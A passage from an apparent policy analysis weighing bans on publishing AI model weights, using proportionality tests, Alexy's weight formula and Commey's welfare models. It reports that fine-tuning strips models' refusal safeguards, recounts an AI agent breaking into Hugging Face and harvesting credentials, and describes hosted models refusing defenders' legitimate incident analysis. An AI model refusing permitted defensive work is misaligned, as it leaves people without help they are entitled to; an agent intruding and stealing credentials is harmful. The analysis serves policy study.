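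A head start succeeds if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey calculates the chance of this using the same simple model of waiting times as before. Defenders finish at a rate μ (mu) per year, so they take 1/μ years on average. Adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ per year, and the developer publishes the weights after τ (tau) years.

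The chance that defenders finish during a short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). If the two waits are independent, the chance of both is the product, μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt. Adding this up over every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish first if the developer never published. The second is the chance that either side has finished by the publication date.

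With μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and a window of one year, the first factor is 0.5/4.5 = 0.111 and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5) = 0.989, so P is about 0.11. At Commey's illustrative baseline rates, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the factors over the same window are 2.5/3.45 = 0.725 and 1 − e^(−3.45) = 0.968, so P is about 0.70. The table also includes a case in which adversaries wait five months on average, close to the lag the UK AI Security Institute measured between the best open models and closed ones.

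| Rates per year | Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Success with one year | Success with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, λ = 4 | 2 years | 3 months | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| μ = 2.5, λ = 2.4 | 5 months | 5 months | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | 5 months | 13 months | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Extending the window beyond a year makes almost no difference in any of these cases. Even at the baseline rates, cutting the window to six months only reduces the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.60. Faster defenders would make much more difference. This bears on necessity because, if the ban's only purpose is to give defenders time, a permanent ban does hardly better than a one-year delay.

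The formula describes one typical deployment, so a 70 per cent chance doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the world's computers are safe. It also leaves out faulty fixes and the possibility that one of the selected defenders leaks the model.

The best evidence on how fast defenders work comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Companies that fix their own code could move quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

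Volunteers who maintain free software fixed flaws much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic put the average time for a fix at two weeks, but this presumably leaves out unfinished fixes, which makes maintainers look faster than they are. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. For flaws of every severity, a dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026) showed 1,596 reported and 97 known to be fixed.

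Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called it suspicious that so few flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic explained that most of the 90-day period remained and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also conceded that the project was adding work to an overloaded system. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. That protects more systems, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to fix flaws.

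Zhipu tried a much shorter delay with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards first. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on August 28. In the meantime, according to Tse and colleagues, security partners vetted by Zhipu evaluated the model, and wider access followed. At Commey's baseline rates, a two-week head start would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, since Zhipu's stated purpose was to improve the model rather than to give defenders time to patch vulnerable systems.

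In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the analyst Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model by October 6. This is slightly reassuring, but it covers less than six weeks, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can publish the weights with that training in place, but the training won't stop a determined attacker. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For every model, including five versions that other researchers had hardened, at least one method produced a version that complied with harmful requests and kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge.

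Those five used tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make the safeguards last. In one common form, the developer simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Papers on such defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a developer's own figure for how long a defence lasts.

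Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worth having, because many people who would misuse a model are not experts. Commey compares two releases of the same model, one with safeguards and one without. If the releases are otherwise alike, the safeguards are worth having when

δm > βfd

The left side is the harm they prevent, where m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse and δ (delta) is the share of it they deter. The right side is the protection lost because a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some legitimate security work. Here d is the defenders' capability, f is the fraction of it lost to such refusals, and β (beta) is the harm that each unit of capability prevents.

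Commey's illustrative inputs are δ = 0.62, m = 0.62, f = 0.13 and d = 1.5. With β set to 1, the safeguards prevent 0.38 units of harm a year and impose a loss of 0.20, so they are worth having. They would not be if they deterred less than about 31 per cent of opportunistic misuse.

Safeguards could easily fail to deter opportunists, who don't have to remove them themselves. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately stripped the safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Once one skilled person has stripped a model, others can simply download it. Hosting sites could restore some of the deterrent by taking down stripped copies of the most capable models. The copies would survive elsewhere, but some opportunists wouldn't bother to look for them.

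Safeguards are easy to add to an open release, but they can't replace a ban aimed at criminal groups or states. They are a closer substitute when the aim is to stop casual misuse.

### Publishing a model that never learned the dangerous part

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it not to answer. A developer can instead remove the relevant texts from the training data, so an attacker has much less to recover.

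In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of biology training data. They searched the data for documents containing suspicious terms, used a small AI model to check some of the results, and removed the unwanted documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. They then trained several models from scratch. The filtered models did badly on proxy questions for knowledge of biological weapons, but did as well as unfiltered models on everything else that was tested. They resisted as many as 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

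This result is impressive, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model. Filtering would probably most hinder a novice who depends on the model to know what to look for, which suits a law meant to delay novices.

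Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. Modular training might avoid this. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small groups of extra neurons to a model, one for each dangerous subject. When the model trained on virology texts, most or all of the learning took place in the virology group. Deleting that group afterwards removed that knowledge about as well as filtering did, and fine-tuning on harmful data did not easily restore it. With four groups, one training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations.

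A developer could use this method to publish the weights without the virology group and keep the full version for vetted laboratories. Unlike a ban, this would leave the public with a nearly complete model. The method might also work when some data is unlabeled. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training texts, it isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did.

The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, acknowledges that the team measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks, and that Anthropic had not used the method in any of its products. A more basic problem, which it also raises, is that some dangerous abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge to separate. This seems more likely for hacking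 than for virology. Finding flaws in a program takes much the same skill as writing good code, so a model without that skill might program poorly.

### Controls outside the model

People who want to make a virus need more than instructions. Many would have to order custom DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening protects against misuse of any model, open or closed, and against people who don't use AI at all.

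AI can also help people get around the screening of DNA orders. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the programs caught on average 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The fix makes no difference if a supplier doesn't screen its orders. Screening also does nothing about cyberattacks, and DNA makers and their customers bear its cost.

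Chip controls act much earlier, by slowing the training of foreign models. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called them the most direct way to stop China from building stronger AI than the United States, and thought they would also help indirectly against misuse. He also said that smuggling was rampant. The American rules have loosened in one respect. Commey notes that a January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval of some fairly advanced chips for China, which officials had previously refused by default.

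Chinese developers published the strongest open models in the world while chip controls were in force. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but they haven't made open releases rare. They also can't affect what an American developer publishes. If the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from criminals next year, chip controls can supplement a publication ban but can't replace it.

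### Proposals that tie openness to tested capability

Several proposals combine these measures into tiers, so that harmless models stay open and only the most dangerous ones face strict limits. This approach is attractive under the necessity test because the restrictions increase with the danger. The proposals differ on who decides and on what limits apply in the top tier.

In their 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes develop thresholds for restricting access to models, and that developers apply them. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical researchers apply for access to genetic data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an environment that doesn't give them its weights.

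Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer and sort models into three zones. The developer releases a green model in full, stages or restricts the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. The thresholds depend partly on how well society can defend itself, so the same model could move from red to yellow as defences improve.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, are the strictest. They would never allow public weights for a model at or near the frontier. They prefer that an independent body assign the tiers. This body would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, then apply the highest tier that any one of these indicates.

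| Proposal | Who assigns the tier | Weights in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using standards from safety institutes | Download for verified researchers, or none |
| Tse and colleagues | Developers | Release suspended until a new evaluation |
| Toh and Jain | Preferably an independent body | Never public |

Toh and Jain's top tier would be the hardest to justify as necessary. Frontier status depends on how a model ranks against others, so some model will always be at the frontier even if none is dangerous. Their rule can also apply on the basis of one criterion, so it could restrict a weak model because of the field where people use it. A limit based on what the model enables people to do would restrict less and should protect about as well.

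Tse and colleagues' proposal has the opposite weakness. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but the last stage put the full weights online with safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found to be weak. Staging delays access, which reduces the danger only if someone uses the time to prepare.

Verified downloads are also risky because a single leak makes the weights public. If 500 research groups hold a copy and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63 per cent. A sandbox avoids this risk but gives researchers less freedom. So verified downloads may work as well as a ban when a few dozen groups hold copies, but not when hundreds do.

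### Podchasov and measures that burden everyone

Most people who download a model do not want to attack anyone. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a measure that burdened all users to reach a few.

In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to hand over information that would help decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism-related activities. The six had used an optional kind of chat that Telegram couldn't read. Telegram refused, saying it could comply only by creating a back door that would weaken encryption for all its users. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order in the Russian courts and lost.

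The European court ruled in his favour. It accepted that Russia had legitimate aims, such as preventing crime and protecting national security. But a back door would expose everyone, including people who posed no threat, and criminals could use it too. The court also noted that there were ways to investigate encrypted messages without weakening the encryption. It concluded that a legal duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate.

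The judges did not work out whether the other methods would catch as many suspects. The strict reading of necessity calls for that comparison, because a slower or less reliable method is not equally effective. When a measure burdens everyone, it may be enough for European judges that reasonable alternatives exist.

Developers could cite the Telegram case to oppose a publication ban, since a ban would deprive thousands of lawful users of a model to stop a handful of attackers. The comparison is imperfect because the Russian authorities knew which six people they wanted and could investigate them individually, while a government usually can't know in advance who will misuse a model. Telegram's users would also have lost security they already had, whereas a publication ban withholds a new model and leaves users with all the older ones.

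The case is more useful against a use ban, which would restrict every law-abiding company in the country and miss nearly all the attackers.

### What a comparison would have to measure

To compare alternatives fairly, a reviewer has to judge them against the same aim by choosing one group of attackers, one kind of harm and one period, then estimating how much danger would remain under each measure. Otherwise a government can reject DNA screening for not stopping hackers, or a head start for defenders for not stopping biological viruses. The reviewer should also consider combinations, since filtered weights and DNA screening might together achieve the aim even if neither does alone.

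| Alternative | What the reviewer would need to know | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How often testers miss an ability that attackers later bring out | Developers, including those whose models pass |
| Head start for defenders | How long a fix takes to reach users, and how many exposed systems get it | Software maintainers, and users who wait for the weights |
| Removable safeguards | How many opportunists they deter once stripped copies are available | Users whose legitimate requests the model refuses |
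| Filtering and modular training | Whether the removal holds in the largest models and on real tasks | Researchers who need the missing knowledge |
| DNA screening | How many dangerous orders get past every supplier | DNA makers and their customers |
| Chip controls | How much longer foreign developers take to catch up | Chip makers and foreign buyers |

Project Glasswing shows that a developer can collect some of this information while a release is under way. Its published figures cover events only up to the fix, but users remain exposed until they install it. Commey argues that without records of deployment, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that never protected anyone.

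### The three measures

The use ban fails this step if its aim is to prevent misuse. It would do so little to stop attackers that requiring American hosting companies to screen for attacks would work at least as well, while letting other companies keep using the models.

Hidden flaws in American products are a harder case. The government could require companies to test any model, from any country, before putting it into a sensitive product, and to disclose which model they used. This would also catch flawed American models, which the ban would ignore. But a test might miss a flaw that someone hid deliberately and that appears only in rare circumstances. A ban limited to military systems and critical infrastructure could therefore pass. It is hard to see why a bakery's accounting software would need the same rule. If the worry is dependence on China, companies in important sectors could keep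 a tested replacement ready.

A publication ban can pass on the strict reading only if it is narrow. None of the alternatives has been shown to work equally well against a model that is highly capable of hacking. Defenders patch too slowly, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody knows how to remove the hacking ability without damaging the model's other abilities. For biology, filtering and modular training are promising enough that a ban should allow for them. If a developer can show that the dangerous ability is gone and that attackers can't easily restore it, withholding the weights no longer serves the aim.

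A ban should also lapse once equally capable weights are available elsewhere, which may take only a few months. After that, withholding one model delays hardly anyone, so a temporary ban would do about as well as a permanent one and restrict much less. One good objection is that if several countries had agreed to hold back, automatic expiry would let a single country break the agreement for all of them.

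The testing duty meets the necessity requirement most easily. Voluntary testing is milder, but some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released models without publishing comparable tests. Checking models after release is also milder, but it comes too late to keep the weights from anyone. If developers only had to notify the government and wait, officials would have time to warn defenders but no power to stop a developer who ignored a bad result. The testing duty could still fail if it covered too much. Small models that are clearly harmless should be exempt, and developers should be free to publish if the testers miss their deadline without finding a danger.

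## Balancing: whether the safety gain justifies the loss

A measure that reaches the fourth step does some good, and nobody has found a milder one that would do as much. The reviewer must then decide whether that good is worth what people lose. The size of the loss mostly doesn't matter in the earlier steps. On the strict reading of necessity, a ban passes if it prevents two more attacks a year than a milder rule would, even if it ends the work of a thousand researchers.

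### Alexy's law of balancing

Judges often weigh two interests without stating how much each one counts. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy developed the best-known account of how they could do this openly. Under his "law of balancing", the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one (Alexy 2003, *On Balancing and Subsumption*).

The reviewer grades how badly the measure interferes with the right and how important the competing aim is, then compares the two grades. Alexy uses three grades: light, moderate and serious. To grade the aim, the reviewer asks how badly it would suffer if the government did nothing. The reviewer is therefore comparing the harm from acting with the harm from not acting.

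Alexy finds this reasoning in a German case about health warnings on tobacco. A compulsory warning interferes only lightly with a producer's business, while smoking is a grave danger to health, so the Federal Constitutional Court considered it obvious that the warning was justified. A ban on all tobacco products would be a serious interference and a much harder case.

He argues that the method also works when the harms can't be quantified. A satirical magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the damages as a serious interference with free expression, because they could make the magazine more timid. "Born murderer" was one of a series of silly nicknames for public figures and did the officer moderate harm at most, so damages for it were disproportionate.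 The court let the damages for "cripple" stand because that word humiliated him, which made the harm serious on both sides.

### The weight formula

Alexy expresses the comparison as a quotient, with the right on top and the aim below:

Q = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ | How severely the measure interferes with the right | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
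| I₂ | How severely the aim would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| W₁, W₂ | The abstract weights of the right and the aim, meaning their general importance apart from the case | 1, 2 or 4 |
| R₁ | How reliable the evidence is that the measure harms the right | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |
| R₂ | How reliable the evidence is that the measure protects the aim | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |

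If Q is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate; if Q is below 1, the measure passes. If Q is exactly 1, the result is a stalemate, and Alexy concludes in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that the legislature may adopt the measure or not. When the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out.

The severity values double at each grade because Alexy thinks that a right should resist more and more strongly as the interference grows. The reliability values reflect a second law: the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. Alexy doesn't regard any of these numbers as measurements. Each stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", that somebody has to defend with arguments. (Some critics doubt that such different values can share a scale at all.)

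Germany's prohibition of cannabis shows how the terms interact and how a court could abuse them. The Constitutional Court upheld the prohibition although it found the evidence for it merely plausible. The aim's side of the quotient was therefore at most 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the prohibition could survive only if the interference with liberty was no more than moderate. Alexy infers that rating from the fact that the prohibition was upheld. This is a legitimate way to work out what a judgment assumed, but a court that chose its ratings this way could justify whatever it had already decided.

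### The sum for a publication ban

The same calculation applies to a publication ban. The loss of openness seems moderate if the ban covers only the most capable models. Older models' weights stay available and the developer can still sell hosted access, but researchers can't examine the newest models and companies can't run them privately. This loss is certain because the ban directly stops publication. The harm the ban is meant to prevent, such as an epidemic or an attack that shuts down hospitals, is serious. We assume for now that openness and safety have equal abstract weight.

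If the evidence that the ban would prevent the harm is only "not evidently false", the quotient is (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/4) = 2, and openness prevails. If the evidence is plausible, the quotient is (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 1, a tie. If it is reliable, the quotient is (2 × 1) / (4 × 1) = 1/2, and the ban prevails. The ban, the right and the danger are the same in all three cases, so the rating of the evidence decides the outcome.

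A government therefore can't justify a weakly supported ban by describing the disaster more vividly, because the harm already has the highest rating. The government needs better evidence or a milder ban. The table also shows the results for a lighter or heavier loss.

| Evidence that the ban prevents serious harm | Light loss | Moderate loss | Serious loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
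| Plausible (1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reliable (1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The ban wins or ties when the loss is light, and loses or ties when it is serious. The abstract weight given to each right can also change the result. Alexy gives the right to life more weight than a general freedom to act as one likes. If a reviewer gave life a weight of 4 and the freedom to publish a weight of 2, every figure in the table would halve, and a ban with a moderate loss would win on plausible evidence. This argument is stronger for a ban aimed at biological weapons than for one aimed at hackers who steal customer records.

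The evidence rating has to cover every step in the case for a ban: that the model can do the harm, that attackers want to use it, and that the ban would keep it from them. Direct tests support the claim that models can hack. The Decoder reports Amodei's statement that AI companies already see people trying to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks. This shows that some people try, but not how many would succeed with open weights. Whether the ban would keep such a model from attackers depends mostly on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable one.

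For a model clearly better at hacking than any model with public weights, "plausible" seems a fair rating for the whole chain, which produces a tie. For biology the rating is lower or at best the same. The largest laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from AI, though the models have changed since then. Once a comparable foreign model can be downloaded, it becomes very hard to argue that the ban keeps the ability from attackers.

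### What open weights are worth

The loss, like the risk, should be measured at the margin. A ban deprives users of whatever advantage the withheld model has over the best one they could still use.

Savings are the easiest benefit of open models to quantify. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimate, according to MIT Sloan, that open models cost 87 per cent less to run than closed models and reach about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at release. If users switched to open models wherever it made sense, average spending would fall by more than 70 per cent, saving about $25 billion a year worldwide.

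Users could have made this saving but mostly hadn't. At the time of the study, closed models processed nearly 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. People may have stayed with closed models out of habit or ignorance, or because they valued something that price and test scores don't capture. The open share has since risen to 69.1 per cent, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so they are a poor sample of all users, and these figures measure tokens rather than spending.

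A narrow publication ban would eliminate only a small part of the $25 billion, because existing models would stay available and keep getting cheaper to run. A use ban would harm American companies more directly by depriving them of cheap models like Kimi K3, which ranked among the top three on one index, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

Attackers also benefit from low prices. Commey cites UK AI Security Institute estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attack on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude labour and an attacker's other expenses. Still, a reviewer who counts cheap computing as a benefit of openness should also count it as part of the danger.

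The gains for research are better documented, although nobody has quantified them. Lee and colleagues cite work in which researchers used open models to audit training data, discover how brittle safeguards are, and develop fine-tuning methods that make models safer. Other projects made models faster and cheaper to adapt. Much of the evidence that safeguards can be removed exists only because researchers could attack open weights themselves. Most such work can continue on last year's models. But some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so a ban would take away knowledge about them that is needed for safety decisions.

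Open models also put downward pressure on prices and give customers an alternative to closed ones. Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter emphasised that a company with its own copy of a model won't become locked into a single provider or lose what it has built. Brookings adds, correctly, that a car or a rescue drone may not be able to wait tens of milliseconds for a distant server. But a ban on the most capable models would have little effect on such uses, because small models would stay legal and the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would not fit in a drone. The effect on competition is more serious, because the strongest open models are the ones that compete with the leading closed ones.

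Privacy matters most to people who can't send their data to anyone else. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for professional uses such as handling sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. Some of these users could accept a hosted model under a strict contract, but others may have a duty to keep the data on their own machines. How much that second group loses from a restriction depends on whether an older or smaller open model can do the job.

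Governments want independence too. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Of the 40 language model projects that disclose how they are building their model, 19 started from existing open weights, 17 from scratch and 4 did both, so more than half depend to some extent on weights that someone else published.

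Their interest in open weights probably grew in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan predicting that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin.

It is doubtful that adopting open-weight models makes countries independent. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, because China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and keeps the customer dependent. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, unlike a hosted service, but it still depends on someone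 else for the next version.

The overall loss from a ban on releasing a few of the most capable models seems moderate, provided that hosted access remains available on fair terms. The loss would be serious if the ban also covered last year's models.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most vivid evidence for openness is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the security team turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacking AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the dataset-processing software, letting the agent run its own code on the company's machines. Over a weekend it collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters.

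The team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and the hosted models' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings quotes a later Hugging Face post that named Claude Opus and Fable as models that had refused much of the work.

The team used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, trace which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company during the analysis.

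A safeguard on hosted models hindered a real defence, and open weights solved the problem. However, this account comes from one company, whose business is hosting open models. Commey points out that nobody ran a matched comparison, so it is unclear how much difference GLM-5.2 made.

The incident is also weak evidence about what helps attackers. OpenAI's investigation in August found that an unreleased research model, which the company had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. As far as anyone knows, ordinary hosted access didn't cause the break-in, and nothing suggests that publishing more weights would have prevented it.

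The defenders' need for a model they can run themselves does not mean that everyone must be able to download it. Commey suggests that incident responders could keep a vetted private copy, or that providers could offer verified responders an emergency mode. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

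The incident counts mainly against a use ban, since a ban on publishing future models would have left GLM-5.2 available.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer that withholds weights today can publish them next year, but nobody can recall them once they are published. Alexy's formula has no separate term for irreversibility, but a reviewer can rate a permanent harm as more severe than a temporary one. Waiting can also be worthwhile because the developer may learn something in the meantime.

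Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being very dangerous. Publishing it brings 5 units of benefit a year for four years if it is safe, and does 100 units of harm if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 units on average, so it is better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal the danger, the developer could wait and publish the model only if it is safe. Waiting loses a year's benefit but avoids the harm, so it is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 units on average.

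The advantage of waiting disappears if nobody uses the year to test the model. A developer who learns nothing and publishes anyway ends up with 13.5 − 10 = 3.5 units, less than it would get by publishing at once. The result is the same if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model during the delay. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for a pause in which somebody runs tests, but a much weaker one for withholding the weights without testing.

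Restrictions can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Commey mentions attackers breaking into a provider, political capture and failures that hit every customer at once. Brookings warns that a few closed providers could gain too much power and then influence the rules that keep newcomers out. Fortune (2026) reports a critic's claim to have heard from several people that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. The concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on this hearsay, which deserves hardly any weight.

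A legislature can quickly repeal a ban on publishing model weights, and developers can then release the weights they have kept. Bringing back competitors who gave up during the ban is harder, and the companies that profited from it will lobby to keep it. Concentrated control is much easier to undo than publication at first, but it may become harder to undo each year. A restriction that expires unless legislators renew it therefore involves a smaller loss to justify than a permanent one.

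Low-probability catastrophes fit the formula badly. Its highest severity rating is 4, so an attack that closes one hospital for a week and an epidemic that kills millions could both count as "serious". Alexy has a finer scale of nine grades, with values that double from 1 for a trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one. He gives life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street as an example of an extreme mismatch.

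On this scale, a loss in the middle of the moderate range counts as 16. Suppose the harm is very serious, rated 256, and the evidence is only "not evidently false". The quotient is 16 / (256 × 1/4) = 1/4, and the ban prevails easily. The three-grade scale gave 2 for the same strength of evidence, so openness prevailed. The facts about the model are the same, but the finer scale rates the harm at 16 times the loss, whereas the three-grade scale rated it at only twice the loss.

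Alexy accepts that the reliability scale could also have more grades. If it had nine values, each half the one before, from 1 to 1/256, evidence in the middle of the scale would count as 1/16. The quotient would then be 16 / (256 × 1/16) = 1, the same tie as before, and with very weak evidence openness would again prevail. A reviewer who uses a finer scale for severity should therefore use an equally fine one for evidence. Otherwise, the most severe scenarios will almost automatically justify restriction.

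The test must still account for probability, which is different from the reliability of the evidence. We may have excellent evidence that a risk is tiny, or only poor evidence about a large one. The simplest solution is to include probability in the severity rating. If publication adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which is clearly serious. The government would have to give reasons for the figure of one in 10,000, and its opponents could ask the reviewer to treat a small chance of permanent tyranny in the same way. If neither side can support its figure, who should lose depends on who bears the burden of proof.

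### Commey's comparison of four policies

Commey adds harms up instead of sorting them into grades. The welfare of a release policy is its benefit each year minus the harm it allows, with later years discounted, minus a one-time deduction for irreversible losses. At the baseline, this deduction is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions, and zero for controlled access.

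Commey then uses the model to calculate the best policy for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how quickly adversaries find substitutes, how much harm opportunists do and how large the benefits of openness are.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of settings where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% | about 24% |
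| Immediate public release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate public release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Welfare is negative under every policy because, with these inputs, the harms exceed the benefits. Only the ranking matters, and the top two policies are very close. The top-ranked policy gives defenders exclusive access to the AI model for 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allows. Such a long delay scores highest, even though a head start longer than a year hardly improves the defenders' chance of finishing first, because it also postpones opportunistic misuse and the irreversible cost.

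Safeguarded release is best at 43.6 per cent of the settings, but that share is not the probability that it is the right policy. Commey chose the range for each input and spread the settings over those ranges, without evidence that all settings are equally likely. Changing the ranges changes the shares, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. Controlled access is best at 7.7 per cent of the settings with the narrower ranges, 18.3 per cent with the reference ranges and 32.3 per cent with the wide ones.

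In this model, the amount of opportunistic misuse by amateurs and the benefits of openness affect which policy wins at least as much as how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access wins in 2.5 per cent of settings when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of openness rise from the lowest quarter to the highest. Faster substitution by adversaries has a smaller effect, reducing the share from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. Critics of restrictions often rely on this last factor when they argue that serious adversaries will get the capability anyway.

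Commey also derives a threshold for adversaries' speed, using a simpler version of the model. Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let G be the net gain from publication in every other respect, that is, the benefits to users and defenders minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ per year and the discount rate is ρ, withholding the weights prevents a fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) of the harm H. Publication is better when G is larger than the harm that withholding would prevent. Rearranging Commey's result gives the rate above which this is so:

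λ* = ρ × (H/G − 1)

With ρ = 0.35 and H five times as large as G, the threshold is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 a year, or an average wait of about nine months. If adversaries find a substitute sooner than that on average, publication is better.

Suppose instead that sophisticated adversaries wait five months on average for a substitute, which is roughly how far the best open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Withholding then prevents only about 13 per cent of the harm H, so it is justified only if H is at least eight times G. At Commey's slower baseline rate of 0.95, H would need to be only four times G. No threshold applies if G is negative, meaning that opportunists alone would do more harm than openness does good. Publication is then worse however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

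Nobody has measured H or G for any real model. Commey also assumes that more open policies always bring larger benefits, unless all the benefits are equal. Someone who thinks a vetted group of researchers could produce most of the benefit would reject that assumption, and the ranking might change.

### The three measures

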